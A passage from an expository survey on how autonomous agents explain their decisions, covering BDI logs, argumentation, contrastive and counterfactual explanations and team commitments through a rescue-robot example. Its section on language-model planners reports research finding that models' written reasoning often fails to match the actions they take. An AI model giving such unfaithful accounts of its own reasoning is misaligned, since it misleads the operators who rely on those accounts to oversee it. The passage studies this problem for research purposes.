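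AgentSpeaX also defines messages that let one agent ask another why it did something, so S could question R directly. If the action never happened, the reply is an empty set of factors. A dispatcher who asked why R had abandoned the school would also need to be told that R had only deferred it.

The system also isn't ready for R's case, because R's turn began with a new belief. Winikoff and colleagues leave the full treatment of plans triggered by new beliefs to future work, since explaining such a plan requires linking the belief to its cause. In their case study, they also translated the agent's trace by hand into the form the explaining program needs, although they describe software that already extracts the information.

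### What never reaches the log

A robot can't use its log to explain a decision if the component that made the decision doesn't send information to the log. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) therefore propose sending all of a robot's information to a "central executive". This consists of a BDI agent, which makes the high-level decisions, and an explainer, which stores the sensor data, the beliefs drawn from them and the plans those beliefs triggered. Other components may communicate directly with each other, as long as the central executive receives the same information at the same time.

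Their example is a rover that measures radiation at a series of waypoints in a nuclear waste store. On its way from A to B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. If asked why, it could answer that its sensors show an obstacle between A and B and that it mustn't collide with obstacles. It could also send a picture of the obstacle for the operator to check. R could likewise send a photograph of the collapsed bridge, which would probably convince the dispatcher faster than any account of R's reasoning.

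The rover's answer explains why it stopped driving towards B, but not why it chose C over another route to B, or whether it will measure the radiation at B later.

The architecture also allows a "dry run". If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a waypoint, the explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without moving and reports what prevents the move. The dispatcher could use this to ask R why it can't cross the bridge. Luckcuck and colleagues have not implemented the design, so it is unclear how well a single executive would handle the volume of sensor data on a real robot.

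### Arguments for and against a goal

A log of final decisions may leave out considerations that the agent weighed and rejected. *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions* (Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla, 2020) presents a model that keeps them. In this model, a goal must pass four stages before the agent acts on it, and at each stage the agent builds arguments for or against letting it through.

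An argument here is a chain of facts and rules that leads to a conclusion. Some rules always hold, while others are defeasible, meaning they usually hold but allow exceptions. One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or one of the facts the other rests on. The agent looks for a preferred extension, which is a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that attack any outside argument that attacks one of them. The set also can't be made larger without losing these properties. A goal's progress depends on which arguments are in the set.

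A rescue robot, BOB, has found a 32-year-old man with an open fracture of the arm. It can take him to hospital or send him to a shelter. Someone has also called for help from another zone, (2, 6).

| Stage | What the agent asks | Hospital | Call for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Does the situation give a reason for this goal? | Yes, the man is severely injured | Yes, someone has asked for help |
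| Evaluation | Does anything make it impossible? | Perhaps, since the beliefs about a free bed conflict | Nothing found |
| Deliberation | Is it compatible with the other goals, or the most valuable one? | It is the most valuable | No argument for choosing it |
| Checking | Is there a plan, and are conditions right? | Yes | Not reached |

A goal that passes these stages becomes active, then pursuable, then chosen and finally executive, which corresponds to an intention. The hospital goal passes every stage. The shelter goal fails at the first because it requires that the man not be severely injured. The call for help stays pursuable, much like R's deferred search of the school.

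BOB keeps a goal memory for each goal. Each row records a status that the goal reached or failed to reach, and the arguments and attacks that decided it. From this memory, BOB can give a partial explanation, which uses only the arguments it accepted, or a complete one, which also includes those it rejected.

At the end of the day, someone asks BOB why it took the man to hospital instead of sending him to the shelter. BOB's partial explanation is that the man had an open fracture of the arm, which counted as a severe injury, so it took him to hospital. The complete explanation adds that a broken arm doesn't normally count as a severe injury, but an open fracture always does. A supervisor who knows the rule about broken arms needs the complete explanation, because the partial one doesn't show that BOB considered the rule.

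BOB would do worse if someone asked why it hadn't gone to zone (2, 6). The memory of that goal records that BOB did not choose it, but the set of arguments beside this entry is empty because BOB found no argument for or against choosing it. The explanation, that taking the man to hospital was worth more, is in the memory of the hospital goal. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues acknowledge that a satisfactory answer may need more than one goal memory. An answer will nearly always need more than one when the agent has deferred one goal in favour of another.

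### The hospital bed

At the evaluation stage, BOB has two conflicting beliefs. It has stored as a fact that there is no bed for the man, which would rule out the hospital. It also knows that new beds have arrived, and a defeasible rule allows it to conclude from this that a bed is available. The two arguments attack each other, which leaves two preferred extensions, one with a bed available and one without. BOB chooses the first because the second would block the goal.

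BOB's evidence does not support that choice and, if anything, counts against it, because the choice lets a rule that allows exceptions override a stored fact. BOB could deliver an injured man to a hospital that has no room for him while another caller waits.

BOB's goal memory contains the conflict between its two beliefs about the bed. A complete explanation should include both beliefs, because by definition it combines the stored arguments from every stage. But the two complete answers that Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues work out use only the activation stage, and neither mentions a bed. A partial explanation that covered the evaluation stage would give only the accepted side of the conflict, that new beds had arrived and one was available. A supervisor who heard that would have no reason to ring the hospital and check.

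Even a complete explanation would show only that two arguments attacked each other and which one BOB accepted, not that BOB accepted it because its policy favors letting the goal go ahead. The memory can't record that policy because the policy is part of how BOB selects an extension and isn't itself an argument.

If R used the same policy on the bridge, it would accept the dispatcher's map, which shows the bridge open, over its own observation that the bridge is down, because the map lets the original plan proceed. R would then drive to a collapsed bridge. R's log entry therefore states that it settled each conflict by preferring the newer observation, so that an operator knows the rule and can dispute it.

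In 2020, Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues left cancelled goals, and goals that move back to an earlier stage, to future work. *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, a later summary by Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, adds a "cancelled" status and lists conditions that can change a goal's course. The goal may lose the reason that activated it, become impossible, wait longer than a maximum number of cycles, or become incompatible with other goals or less preferred than them. A time limit would give R a distinct reason to report. If R says "I ran out of time", the dispatcher learns that another robot could still do the job, while "it is impossible" suggests otherwise. The summary's sample explanation, from a simulator, still explains only why the hospital goal became active.

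### When an explanation gives the real reason

An explanation can be wrong even if every fact in it is true. Suppose an agent says, "I went to the garage because the bridge is down." Both facts are true, but the agent may have gone for another reason. One way to test the "because" is to change each fact in turn and work out what the agent would have done.

| Bridge | Garage | What R does | Arrival at the school |
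|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Person inside | Garage first, then the detour | By minute 53 |
| Open | Person inside | Garage first, then the bridge | Minute 28 |
| Down | Empty | Detour to the school | Minute 35 |
| Open | Empty | Bridge to the school | Minute 10 |

R would still go to the garage first if the bridge were open, because it has to get there by minute 7 to free the person in time and would not reach the school until minute 10. It would not go to the garage if nobody were there. So the person is the reason R turned, and the bridge affects only how late R will be. A dispatcher who thought the bridge was the reason might find R another crossing and expect it to turn round.

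Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, recommend tests of this kind. Their scoresheet is a form for assessing how well a system explains itself, and one section covers "veracity", whether explanations match the system's actual reasoning. They have the most confidence in explanations that come directly from the part of the system that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did and considered, like an aircraft's black box. If a separate model produces the explanations, the developers have to show that it agrees with the part that makes the decisions. A tester can also identify an incomplete explanation by finding two situations in which the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only what they have in common.

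They filled in the scoresheet for six systems. A search and rescue simulation built with TriQPAN got a high rating for reliability because its explanations come from logs. They asked ChatGPT for travel recommendations, and it could answer many kinds of question about its suggestions, but they found no information about any steps to make those answers reflect its actual reasons. So far only the scoresheet's creators have used it, and two of the three also developed TriQPAN. The reliability rating is based on how a system produces its explanations, and an explanation taken from a log with an outdated label, like the one the drone might have, could still be misleading.

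*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a program that automatically searches for the real causes of a robot's decisions. A behaviour tree is a branching set of conditions and actions that a robot works through repeatedly. The program saves snapshots of the tree and the robot's situation, builds a model of what affects what, and changes stored values to see which changes would have led to a different decision. In one example, a robot that runs memory exercises ends a session because the user's frustration is 0.8. It would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or lower.

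To test the program, they generated random trees and changed one fact at a time, so they knew the true cause of any difference in behaviour. In 1,113 of 1,800 comparisons, the change made no difference. In the other 687, the program's explanations always included the true cause, and it always took less than half a second. But it gave 3.7 explanations on average and as many as 14, so a dispatcher would still need help choosing among them. The results also depend on an accurate model. If the model doesn't include the fact that rising water shortens a person's remaining time, the program can't identify the water as a cause.

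### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Sometimes there is no log to read, for instance because the robot belongs to another agency. An observer can then only infer what it is trying to do. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that builds a map of an agent's behaviour from many observations. It estimates how often the agent takes action a in state s and how often this leads to state s′:

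P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The observer lists things the agent might want. The strength of an intention is the probability that the agent, from its present state, will end up doing the desired thing in the right circumstances. Montese has applied the method to self-driving cars, where it can produce explanations like "the car stopped because it had a strong intention to avoid a collision."

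This measure combines what the agent wants with what it can do. Suppose a robot heads for the school 90% of the time, but the road is passable only half the time. The strength of its intention is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Another robot heads for the school only half the time, on a road that is passable 90% of the time, and also scores 0.45. Montese is working on a correction that compares the score with the highest value the agent could reach if it always chose the best action. The highest values for these robots are 0.5 and 0.9, so the first is doing nearly all it can and the second isn't.

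A more basic problem is that the method needs many observations of situations similar to R's, and a robot may encounter a collapsed bridge and a flooding garage together only once. Montese also notes that existing methods of this kind assume that an agent pursues one goal, or the most probable of several. An observer might correctly infer that R is heading for the garage without knowing whether it plans to go on to the school. Explaining how an agent ranks several goals at once is still work in progress.

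### Accounts written by language-model planners

Some newer robots plan with a language model, which often writes out a line of reasoning before the plan. This text does not necessarily describe the computation that determined the action, even though it is in plain language and immediately available as an explanation.

*SafeInferCom* (2026) describes "reasoning–response inconsistency" in language models that plan for robots. A model may find a valid plan while reasoning and then lose it as it continues, or it may finish with a valid plan that never appeared in its reasoning. In the second case, the robot does the right thing, but an operator who reads the reasoning won't find out why.

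The most detailed measurements come from driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive camera images, write a short account of the situation and plan a path for the car. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the path. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. In 200 scenes, further training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

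To test each account's consistency, Foutter and colleagues then checked whether the description matched the scene, the justification followed from the description, the decision followed from the justification, and the path matched both. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model trained only on examples passed all the checks 27.7% of the time. Additional training for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. When the model was also rewarded for consistency, it reached 61.4%, though its paths were slightly less accurate. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the accounts and agreed with the majority of human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

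Rare events are closer to R's situation, and the results for them were much worse. Foutter and colleagues edited 66 scenes to add hazards such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, then counted how often a model both reacted properly and gave the hazard as its reason. The best model did this in five scenes (7.6%) and the others in about three (4.5%). That difference is too small to mean much, but every model failed in more than 90% of the scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, a model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Another wrote that it would yield but steered without braking.

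None of the models had seen AI-edited images in training, so the test may exaggerate the problem, and a rescue robot with a different design might do better. But passing every check wouldn't prove that an account was faithful, because a model can write a consistent justification and choose its path by some other process. Foutter and colleagues describe a stricter test, which replaces a decision in the written reasoning, such as "keep to the lane", with "turn right" and checks whether the car turns right. If it doesn't, the reasoning wasn't controlling the car. They consider this test generally impractical to use in training.

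The same doubt appears in research on BDI agents. Montese asks whether reliable explanations are always possible once an agent contains a language model. In their work on AgentSpeaX, Winikoff and colleagues point out that plans written by a language model lack the stable structure that makes an ordinary BDI agent's decisions traceable. Love and colleagues found that their causal search explained behaviour trees more accurately and faster than a language model did. The language model only had to explain a readable program's decisions, which should be easier than explaining its own.

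A robot with a language-model planner can still keep a useful log of what the model received, the plan it produced and what the robot then did. The log can also include the model's written reasoning, labeled as the model's account rather than as the actual reason. If the dispatcher doubts that account, an engineer can run the planner again with the person removed from its input. This may take several runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the planner keeps sending R to the garage without the person in its input, the person wasn't the reason.

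## Explaining why the agent chose one goal instead of another

When the dispatcher asks "Why did you go to the garage?", R's log contains many facts that could go into an answer, such as the state of its battery and of the bridge. The dispatcher mainly wants to know why R went there instead of to the school. The school is the foil, which is researchers' term for the alternative the questioner has in mind. A contrastive explanation covers only what led the agent to choose its action over the foil.

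### The foil behind the question

Most "why" questions have a foil, an alternative the asker has in mind, even when nobody states it. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with a story used by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A journalist asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. Sutton has explained why he robs banks instead of other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robs anything at all.

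R could misjudge a question in the same way. If the foil is going to the school, the answer is that someone in the garage was about to drown. If the foil is asking the dispatcher first, the answer is that R could spare only about two minutes to wait for a reply.

Miller gives two reasons to explain an act by contrasting it with the foil, the alternative the person asking had in mind. People usually ask because something surprised them, so the foil shows what they expected and what they don't know. The explanation is also simpler, since it can leave out whatever the act and the foil have in common.

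Philosophers disagree about what an explanation of one choice over another must cite. David Lewis wanted an event in the history of what happened that would not have been in the history of the alternative, or foil. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. Peter Lipton required both a cause of what happened and the absence of a corresponding event for the foil. For R, these are a known person in danger in the garage and no known person in danger at the school. The absence matters because a casualty in the garage would not settle the choice if the school were also flooding with people inside.

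Dennis Temple objected that "Why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary question about why P happened and Q didn't. Lipton replied that answering that question would take a full explanation of both, which is more than the questioner wants. On Temple's reading, R would also have to explain everything that kept it from the school, including the bridge.

The agent can also answer by working out what would have happened if it had chosen the foil. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a car that took road A because the alternative would have taken longer. R could answer that the person in the garage would have drowned before R got back from the school.

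Unusually, the foil in R's case was partly real, because R had accepted the school search and was driving towards it. Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is imaginary, from "Why P now, but Q before?", where both happened. The dispatcher could be asking the first question, which is about R's priorities, or the second, which is about what changed.

### Reading reasons off a goal-plan tree

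In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues build explanations from desires, beliefs and valuings, three kinds of reason that the psychologist Bertram Malle found in people's explanations of their own behaviour. Valuings are positive or negative attitudes to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. In an agent's goal-plan tree, a valuing becomes a preference between options.

Their example is Jo, a visiting academic who wants coffee. The kitchen machine makes bad coffee for free but needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has good coffee in her office, if she is in. A shop sells very good coffee. To explain a choice between such options, the program collects:

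- the condition that made the chosen option available;
- the unmet conditions of any options that were unavailable;
- a preference for the chosen option over each available one that the agent passed over.

If Ann is out and Jo goes to the shop for coffee, the explanation is that he had money, Ann wasn't in her office, and he prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee. For each option Jo passed over, the explanation includes a belief if he couldn't take it or a valuing if he didn't want to.

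A dispatcher who hears "I couldn't reach the school" has reason to look for another road, while one who hears "I preferred the garage" has reason to discuss priorities. R could still reach the school by the detour, so an honest explanation has to present its choice as a preference.

The program can also explain the goals behind an action, the later steps that the action prepares for, and any options the agent tried without success. For example, R could explain the detour by saying that it had already tried the bridge without success.

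Saying only that an agent prefers an option explains little, so Winikoff and colleagues label each option with its effects and rank those effects by importance. Their program can then explain that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most. R's options could have labels for danger to known casualties and delay to teammates, with danger ranked first. R could then explain that someone in the garage was in danger, that nobody had confirmed casualties in the school, and that danger to a known casualty matters most.

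People seem to want this kind of detail. In one survey, 109 people ranked five explanations of Jo's behaviour. The two ranked highest were a combination of beliefs and valuings, and a specific comparison of the options by quality and price. In two of the three groups, the vague "This is the best possible coffee available" came last. In a second survey, about a software assistant, including valuings was the feature most strongly linked to a high ranking. Winikoff and Sidorenko also report evidence in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* that explanations with only one factor are too short. These rankings measure what people like, which may differ from what helps them work with an agent.

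### Using the foil as a filter

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) treats "instead of F" as a filter on the full explanation. The filter depends on the closest common ancestor, the lowest point in the tree above both the act and the foil F, where the agent's path separated from the one the questioner expected.

1. **Desires.** The method drops every goal that lies above both the act and the foil, because the agent would have had that goal either way.
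2. **Beliefs about what made the act possible.** It drops the conditions of those shared goals. It also drops whatever earlier actions required, on the assumption that someone who asks about one action found the earlier ones unsurprising.
3. **Beliefs and valuings about other options.** It keeps those that concern the choice at the closest common ancestor and any choices below it on the way to the act. It drops those that concern choices higher up.

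Suppose the coffee agent fetches its own staff card and then gets coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six factors. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had a card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is instead "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's card?", the answer includes only two of these factors, that the agent had a card and that it preferred its own.

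When the questioner doesn't state a foil, the method considers every valid one and drops a factor only if all of them would rule it out. A valid foil is an action the agent didn't take but could have started with if it had chosen differently at some point above the act. For the staff card, valid foils include walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. Applying the rules to these foils brings back all six factors, so the answer here gets shorter only if the questioner names a foil.

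### The garage instead of the school

To compare R's two goals, the method needs a point in the tree where R chose between them. This invented tree adds one.

- Support the rescue (both steps, in order)
  - Leave the depot. Requires a charged battery.
  - Do the next task (choose one)
    - Garage rescue (in order). Available if there is someone in the garage whom R can still save.
      - Drive to the garage. Requires a clear road there.
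      - Free the person.
    - School search (in order). Available if nobody has searched the school.
      - Reach the school (choose one): by the bridge if it is open, or by the detour if it is passable.
      - Lift the door with S.
      - Search the rooms.

The act is "drive to the garage", and the foil is the first step towards the school. Their closest common ancestor is "do the next task".

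| Factor | Kind | Full answer | "Instead of the school" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R wants to support the rescue | Desire | Yes | No, because both tasks serve this goal |
| R wants the person out of the garage | Desire | Yes | Yes |
| R's battery was charged | Belief | Yes | No, because it concerns an earlier action |
| There was someone in the garage whom R could still save | Belief | Yes | Yes |
| The road to the garage was clear | Belief | Yes | Yes |
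| R preferred the garage rescue to the school search | Valuing | Yes | Yes |

In words, the contrastive answer is "I wanted to get someone out of the garage. I could still save them, the road was clear, and I preferred that to searching the school." Here R would give the same answer if the dispatcher didn't name the school as the foil, because the only other branch leads there.

Neither answer mentions the bridge. In this tree, the bridge affects only how R reaches the school, and that choice lies on the branch R didn't take. This agrees with the earlier test, in which R would have gone to the garage even if the bridge had been open.

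The filter can keep information the dispatcher didn't ask for. If "do the next task" had a third option, such as returning to recharge, Winikoff's rules would also keep R's preference for the garage over recharging. The tree also presents the two tasks as alternatives, although R means to do both. A preference between two options doesn't explain why the order matters, so R would have to add that from the timings in its log.

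### Testing the shorter answers

Contrastive explanations are designed to be shorter than full ones, and Winikoff measured the difference. A program generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each, up to five levels deep and with two to five branches at each goal. For every action and every valid foil, it counted the factors in the full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same as the full one grew, so an agent with a large tree could still give a short answer. The conditions in these trees had no meaning, so the test could not show whether the contrastive explanations kept the useful factors.

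Winikoff surveyed 161 people online and excluded 57 who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. The remaining 104 read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search and rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. The median trust scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
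|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

The paper gives median trust scores of 3.0 and 3.17 for full explanations, but 3.0 is the robot's score in one place and the drone's in another. Either way, people trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone).

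Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. With about 35 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but the medians were lower for full explanations than for none.

Winikoff also asked whether the system had done what it should. In two scenarios (the robot flipping a pancake with a spatula and the drone flying towards a charging station), people who had read the full explanation were less likely to think so than people who had read no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff found no such effect for contrastive explanations, and suspects that explanations that are too long or complex reduce confidence.

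Other results varied by scenario. When participants saw both explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the rest. Contrastive explanations improved people's sense of understanding in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041), which could easily be chance. The systems also behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust counted as a good result. The survey can't show whether a contrastive answer would help a dispatcher notice that an agent made a mistake.

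### The drone that left for the charging station

The charging-station scenario is the closest to R's. The drone has accepted a request to guide a responder, but its battery is low, and it flies towards a charging station. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive explanation gives "charging the battery" as the foil and "was not at the charging station" as the reason.

This explanation is true, but it probably answers a question nobody would ask. Someone who knew that the drone had agreed to guide a responder would more likely ask why it wasn't doing so. This is an inference, since Winikoff didn't ask participants which foil they had in mind. Winikoff does suggest this kind of mismatch for the pancake scenario. There, the foil was throwing the pancake in the air, and the filter removed the fact that the pancake was ready to turn.

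Participants' preferences fit this reading. They preferred the full explanation of the drone's behaviour, and this was the clearest preference in the survey (p = 0.000009). The filter had removed the low battery from the answer, presumably because the drone needs to recharge whether it is flying to the station or already there. If the foil had been guiding the responder, the closest common ancestor would have been higher in the tree, and the filter would probably have kept the low battery.

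The full explanation stated that the drone had received no new requests, which may have confused people who had just read that it had accepted one. Neither explanation mentioned whether the drone would come back for the responder.

R could make the same mistake by saying that it drove to the garage instead of freeing the person because it wasn't at the garage yet. Winikoff recommends letting the user state the foil. When an agent has just turned away from a task it accepted, that task is a sensible default foil.

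### When the foil is an earlier commitment

Winikoff's tree doesn't distinguish a task that R had already accepted from any other option. Jasinski's master's thesis, *Geração de explicações contrastivas para seleção de objetivos em agentes BDI* (2022), instead explains the status of goals, building on the model in which a goal becomes active, pursuable, chosen and finally executive. Three of the thesis's question types would suit the dispatcher.

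- **Property:** Why is the school search pursuable instead of executive?
- **Object:** Why is the garage rescue executive while the school search is only pursuable?
- **Time:** Why was the school search executive before minute 0 but only pursuable afterwards?

The third fits an earlier commitment best, because it asks what changed. R can answer that it detected someone in the garage.

If a goal has failed to advance, Jasinski's method looks for missing support, then for obstacles, depending on the stage. In simplified notation, where K is everything the agent believes or can infer:

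missing support = (beliefs that would help the goal advance) − K

obstacles = (beliefs that would block the goal) ∩ K

If neither explains the delay, the method looks for a conflict with a preferred goal. The school search had support and nothing blocked it, so the explanation would be that it conflicted with the garage rescue, which R preferred. The dispatcher can also tell from the word "pursuable" that R hasn't abandoned the search.

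Jasinski's main example is a cleaning robot that has postponed mopping a wet spot. Its mop is broken, its battery is below 40% and its dirt container is more than 80% full. When an operator asks why the robot isn't mopping, the method gives each of these as a separate possible explanation. But any one of them is enough to prevent mopping, so an operator who heard only about the mop might replace it and find that the robot still wouldn't clean the spot. If the operator asks why the robot is sweeping elsewhere instead of mopping, the answer leaves out the broken mop because sweeping doesn't need one, even though the operator still has to fix it.

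A stated preference can also be uninformative. If an agent has no defined ranking of goals, Jasinski has the designer record whichever goal the agent selected as its preferred one, even if the agent chose at random. "I preferred the garage" would then mean only "I chose the garage". R avoids this problem because its log contains the rule it used.

*Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents* (Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2023) develops a method for only the property questions. The method produces a set of beliefs from which an explanation can be built, but not the explanation itself. The thesis also leaves others to choose among the possible answers and put them into words.

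Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, look for the moment when the foil became impossible. Their method works on an agent's log in four steps.

1. Find the plan that produced the act.
2. Find a plan that would have produced the foil. If there are several, take the one whose conditions are most like those of the real plan.
3. List the conditions that the foil's plan required and the real plan didn't.
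4. For each, find the last event before the choice that left the condition unmet.

In one example, a household robot orders beer online instead of getting it from the fridge. The fridge plan required beer in the fridge, and the log shows when the robot stopped believing there was any. Winikoff's method would also identify the lack of beer as the reason, but Ex-Plan adds the logged change in belief, which an operator can check.

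The event that Ex-Plan identifies may still be too close to the decision to explain much. In another example, a car turns left instead of right, and Ex-Plan identifies the moment when "right" stopped being the car's chosen route. The useful reason is the earlier traffic report. Davies and Esfandiari include an optional step that traces an event back to its earlier causes if the log records the links between them. They tested the method on three small programs, but not with people.

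Ex-Plan would suit the question "Why the detour instead of the bridge?" because it would find the moment when R saw that the bridge was down. It could go wrong on "Why the garage instead of the school?" because R has two plans for the school. If Ex-Plan picked the plan that uses the bridge, it would wrongly give the bridge as the reason R turned. If it picked the detour, it would find no road closure to report, because R could still have taken it. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that when several plans are possible, the log must also record why the agent preferred one.

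| Method | What it adds when the foil is an earlier commitment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | The preference that decided between the two tasks | That R had already accepted one of them |
| Jasinski | The status of the earlier task, and a way to ask what changed | Which of several possible answers to give |
| Davies and Esfandiari | The event that made the earlier plan impossible, if there was one | Why R chose between two plans that were both possible |

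Ex-Plan therefore works best for replanning and for goals that have become impossible. A deferred goal was still possible when the agent deferred it, so the agent needs to explain why it preferred another goal and what will happen to the deferred one. At minute 14, R could say both: "I turned because I detected someone in the garage with about 15 minutes left. I could still have reached the school, but not in time to come back for them. I still plan to search the school and will be there by minute 53."

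## What an agent owes its teammates when it drops a shared goal

S is waiting at the school because it expects R at minute 10. When R turns towards the garage, R knows it will miss this appointment, but S doesn't. An agent working alone can postpone or drop a goal without telling anyone. When a team holds a joint commitment, each member must tell the others before treating it as ended.

### The convoy argument

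*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers follow the same signs and rules but do nothing together. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses a convoy of two cars to show why a team needs more than good individual intentions. Driver A leads driver B home until B recognises the way. Each intends to do their part and knows that the other does too.

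Nothing in this arrangement stops A from speeding off if it realises that it doesn't know where B lives, or stops B from pulling over to enjoy the scenery if it recognises the road. The arrangement is fragile even if neither happens. If B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

The argument for a duty to tell runs as follows.

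1. Teammates plan around each other's work. S stays at the door only because it expects R.
2. One member may discover privately that the shared goal is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted.
3. A rational agent that discovers this has to give up the goal.
4. Its teammates don't know, so they go on working or waiting.
5. Allowing members to quit whenever they suspect that a teammate has quit would make things worse, since any doubt would then break up the team.
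6. The member that made the discovery must therefore keep one obligation after giving up the goal, which is to tell the others.

This duty also makes it reasonable for S to keep waiting despite doubts, because S can count on R to tell it if the wait is pointless.

Cohen and Levesque formalize a shared goal as a joint persistent goal (JPG), the team counterpart of an individual's persistent goal. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, include the reason for the goal in their version. Here x and y are the two members, p is the goal and q is the reason. MB stands for mutual belief, which means that both members believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. JPG(x, y, p, q) holds if three conditions are met.

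1. MB(x, y, ¬p): they mutually believe that p hasn't come about yet.
2. MB(x, y, GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p)): they mutually believe that both want p to come about.
3. UNTIL(MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q), WMG(x, y, p, q)): until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

A team member has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has concluded that p is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted and is trying to make that conclusion mutually believed. S can be sure only that R is either still on its way or trying to tell S that it isn't.

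Strictly, the joint goal p lapses as soon as one member gives it up, but that member must still tell its teammates. Levesque and colleagues prove that a member that privately concludes that p is achieved or impossible, and doesn't change its mind, acquires a persistent goal of making this mutually believed.

### Whether a delay counts

R hasn't concluded that the school search is achieved, impossible or unwanted. If the shared goal is "the school is searched", R still has that goal, and the definition doesn't require it to tell S anything. S could wait until minute 53 without R breaking a rule.

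The answer changes if the shared goal includes a time, such as "R and S lift the door at minute 10". The collapsed bridge makes that goal impossible, so R would owe S a message even if the garage were empty. Rescue teams therefore have good reason to commit to meeting times as well as results.

If the bridge were open, R would miss the appointment only because it chose the garage, and the theory handles such choices badly. Smith and Cohen acknowledge that they would like to call a member's simple change of mind a violation of the joint commitment. Their model implies instead that there was never a joint commitment.

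One remedy is to include the exception in the reason, q, for example "no known casualty needs R more urgently". Finding the person makes q false, and R must then make that mutually known. This condition should apply only to the meeting at minute 10, so that R stays committed to searching the school.

R and S then need a new appointment. Smith and Cohen define a counteroffer as a refusal combined with a statement of what the agent would commit to if asked. R can refuse to meet at minute 10 and offer minute 53 instead. They have a new joint commitment only if S accepts, and S might have to decline if it needs to leave at minute 40 to recharge.

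### When a message may not arrive

Suppose R radios S that it isn't coming at minute 10. R doesn't know whether S received the message until S acknowledges it. S doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived until R confirms it, and R's confirmation could get lost too. If any message can fail, no finite exchange produces mutual belief in the strict sense.

Levesque and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that team members can always reach the correct mutual belief. In Smith and Cohen's account, both agents can stop working on a task once one reports that it is finished, but their duties to each other end only when the other replies that it believes the report. Smith and Cohen's proof assumes that messages get through.

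Robot S can stop waiting once it receives robot R's first message, even if its own reply never reaches R. R needs the reply only to know when to stop resending the message.

The team can also set an expiry time, which Levesque and colleagues mention as a possible use of q. If R and S agree in advance that the appointment lapses at minute 20 unless they have met, both are released at that point without radio contact. S loses ten minutes beyond the agreed time instead of 43. This also protects S if R has fallen into the river and can't send anything.

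### When a message is worth its cost

Even a reliable message uses airtime and attention. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* presents STEAM, a teamwork program that uses joint persistent goals but weighs the drawbacks of sending each message. Tambe developed it after simulated military helicopters kept failing in exercises in 1995 and 1996, although their programmers had carefully planned how they would coordinate.

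- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary route around it.
- A commander sent instructions while some members were busy with other tasks, and those members never received them.

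A duty to tell teammates would have prevented the commander's solo return and the unnecessary detour. It could not have helped the company whose scout crashed, because the scout could not send a message. In STEAM, designers therefore also specify which members a shared task depends on. If a task needs a scout and the only scout has crashed, the others can infer that the task has failed. Lifting the door likewise depends on both R and S, so S should treat a long silence from R as a possible failure.

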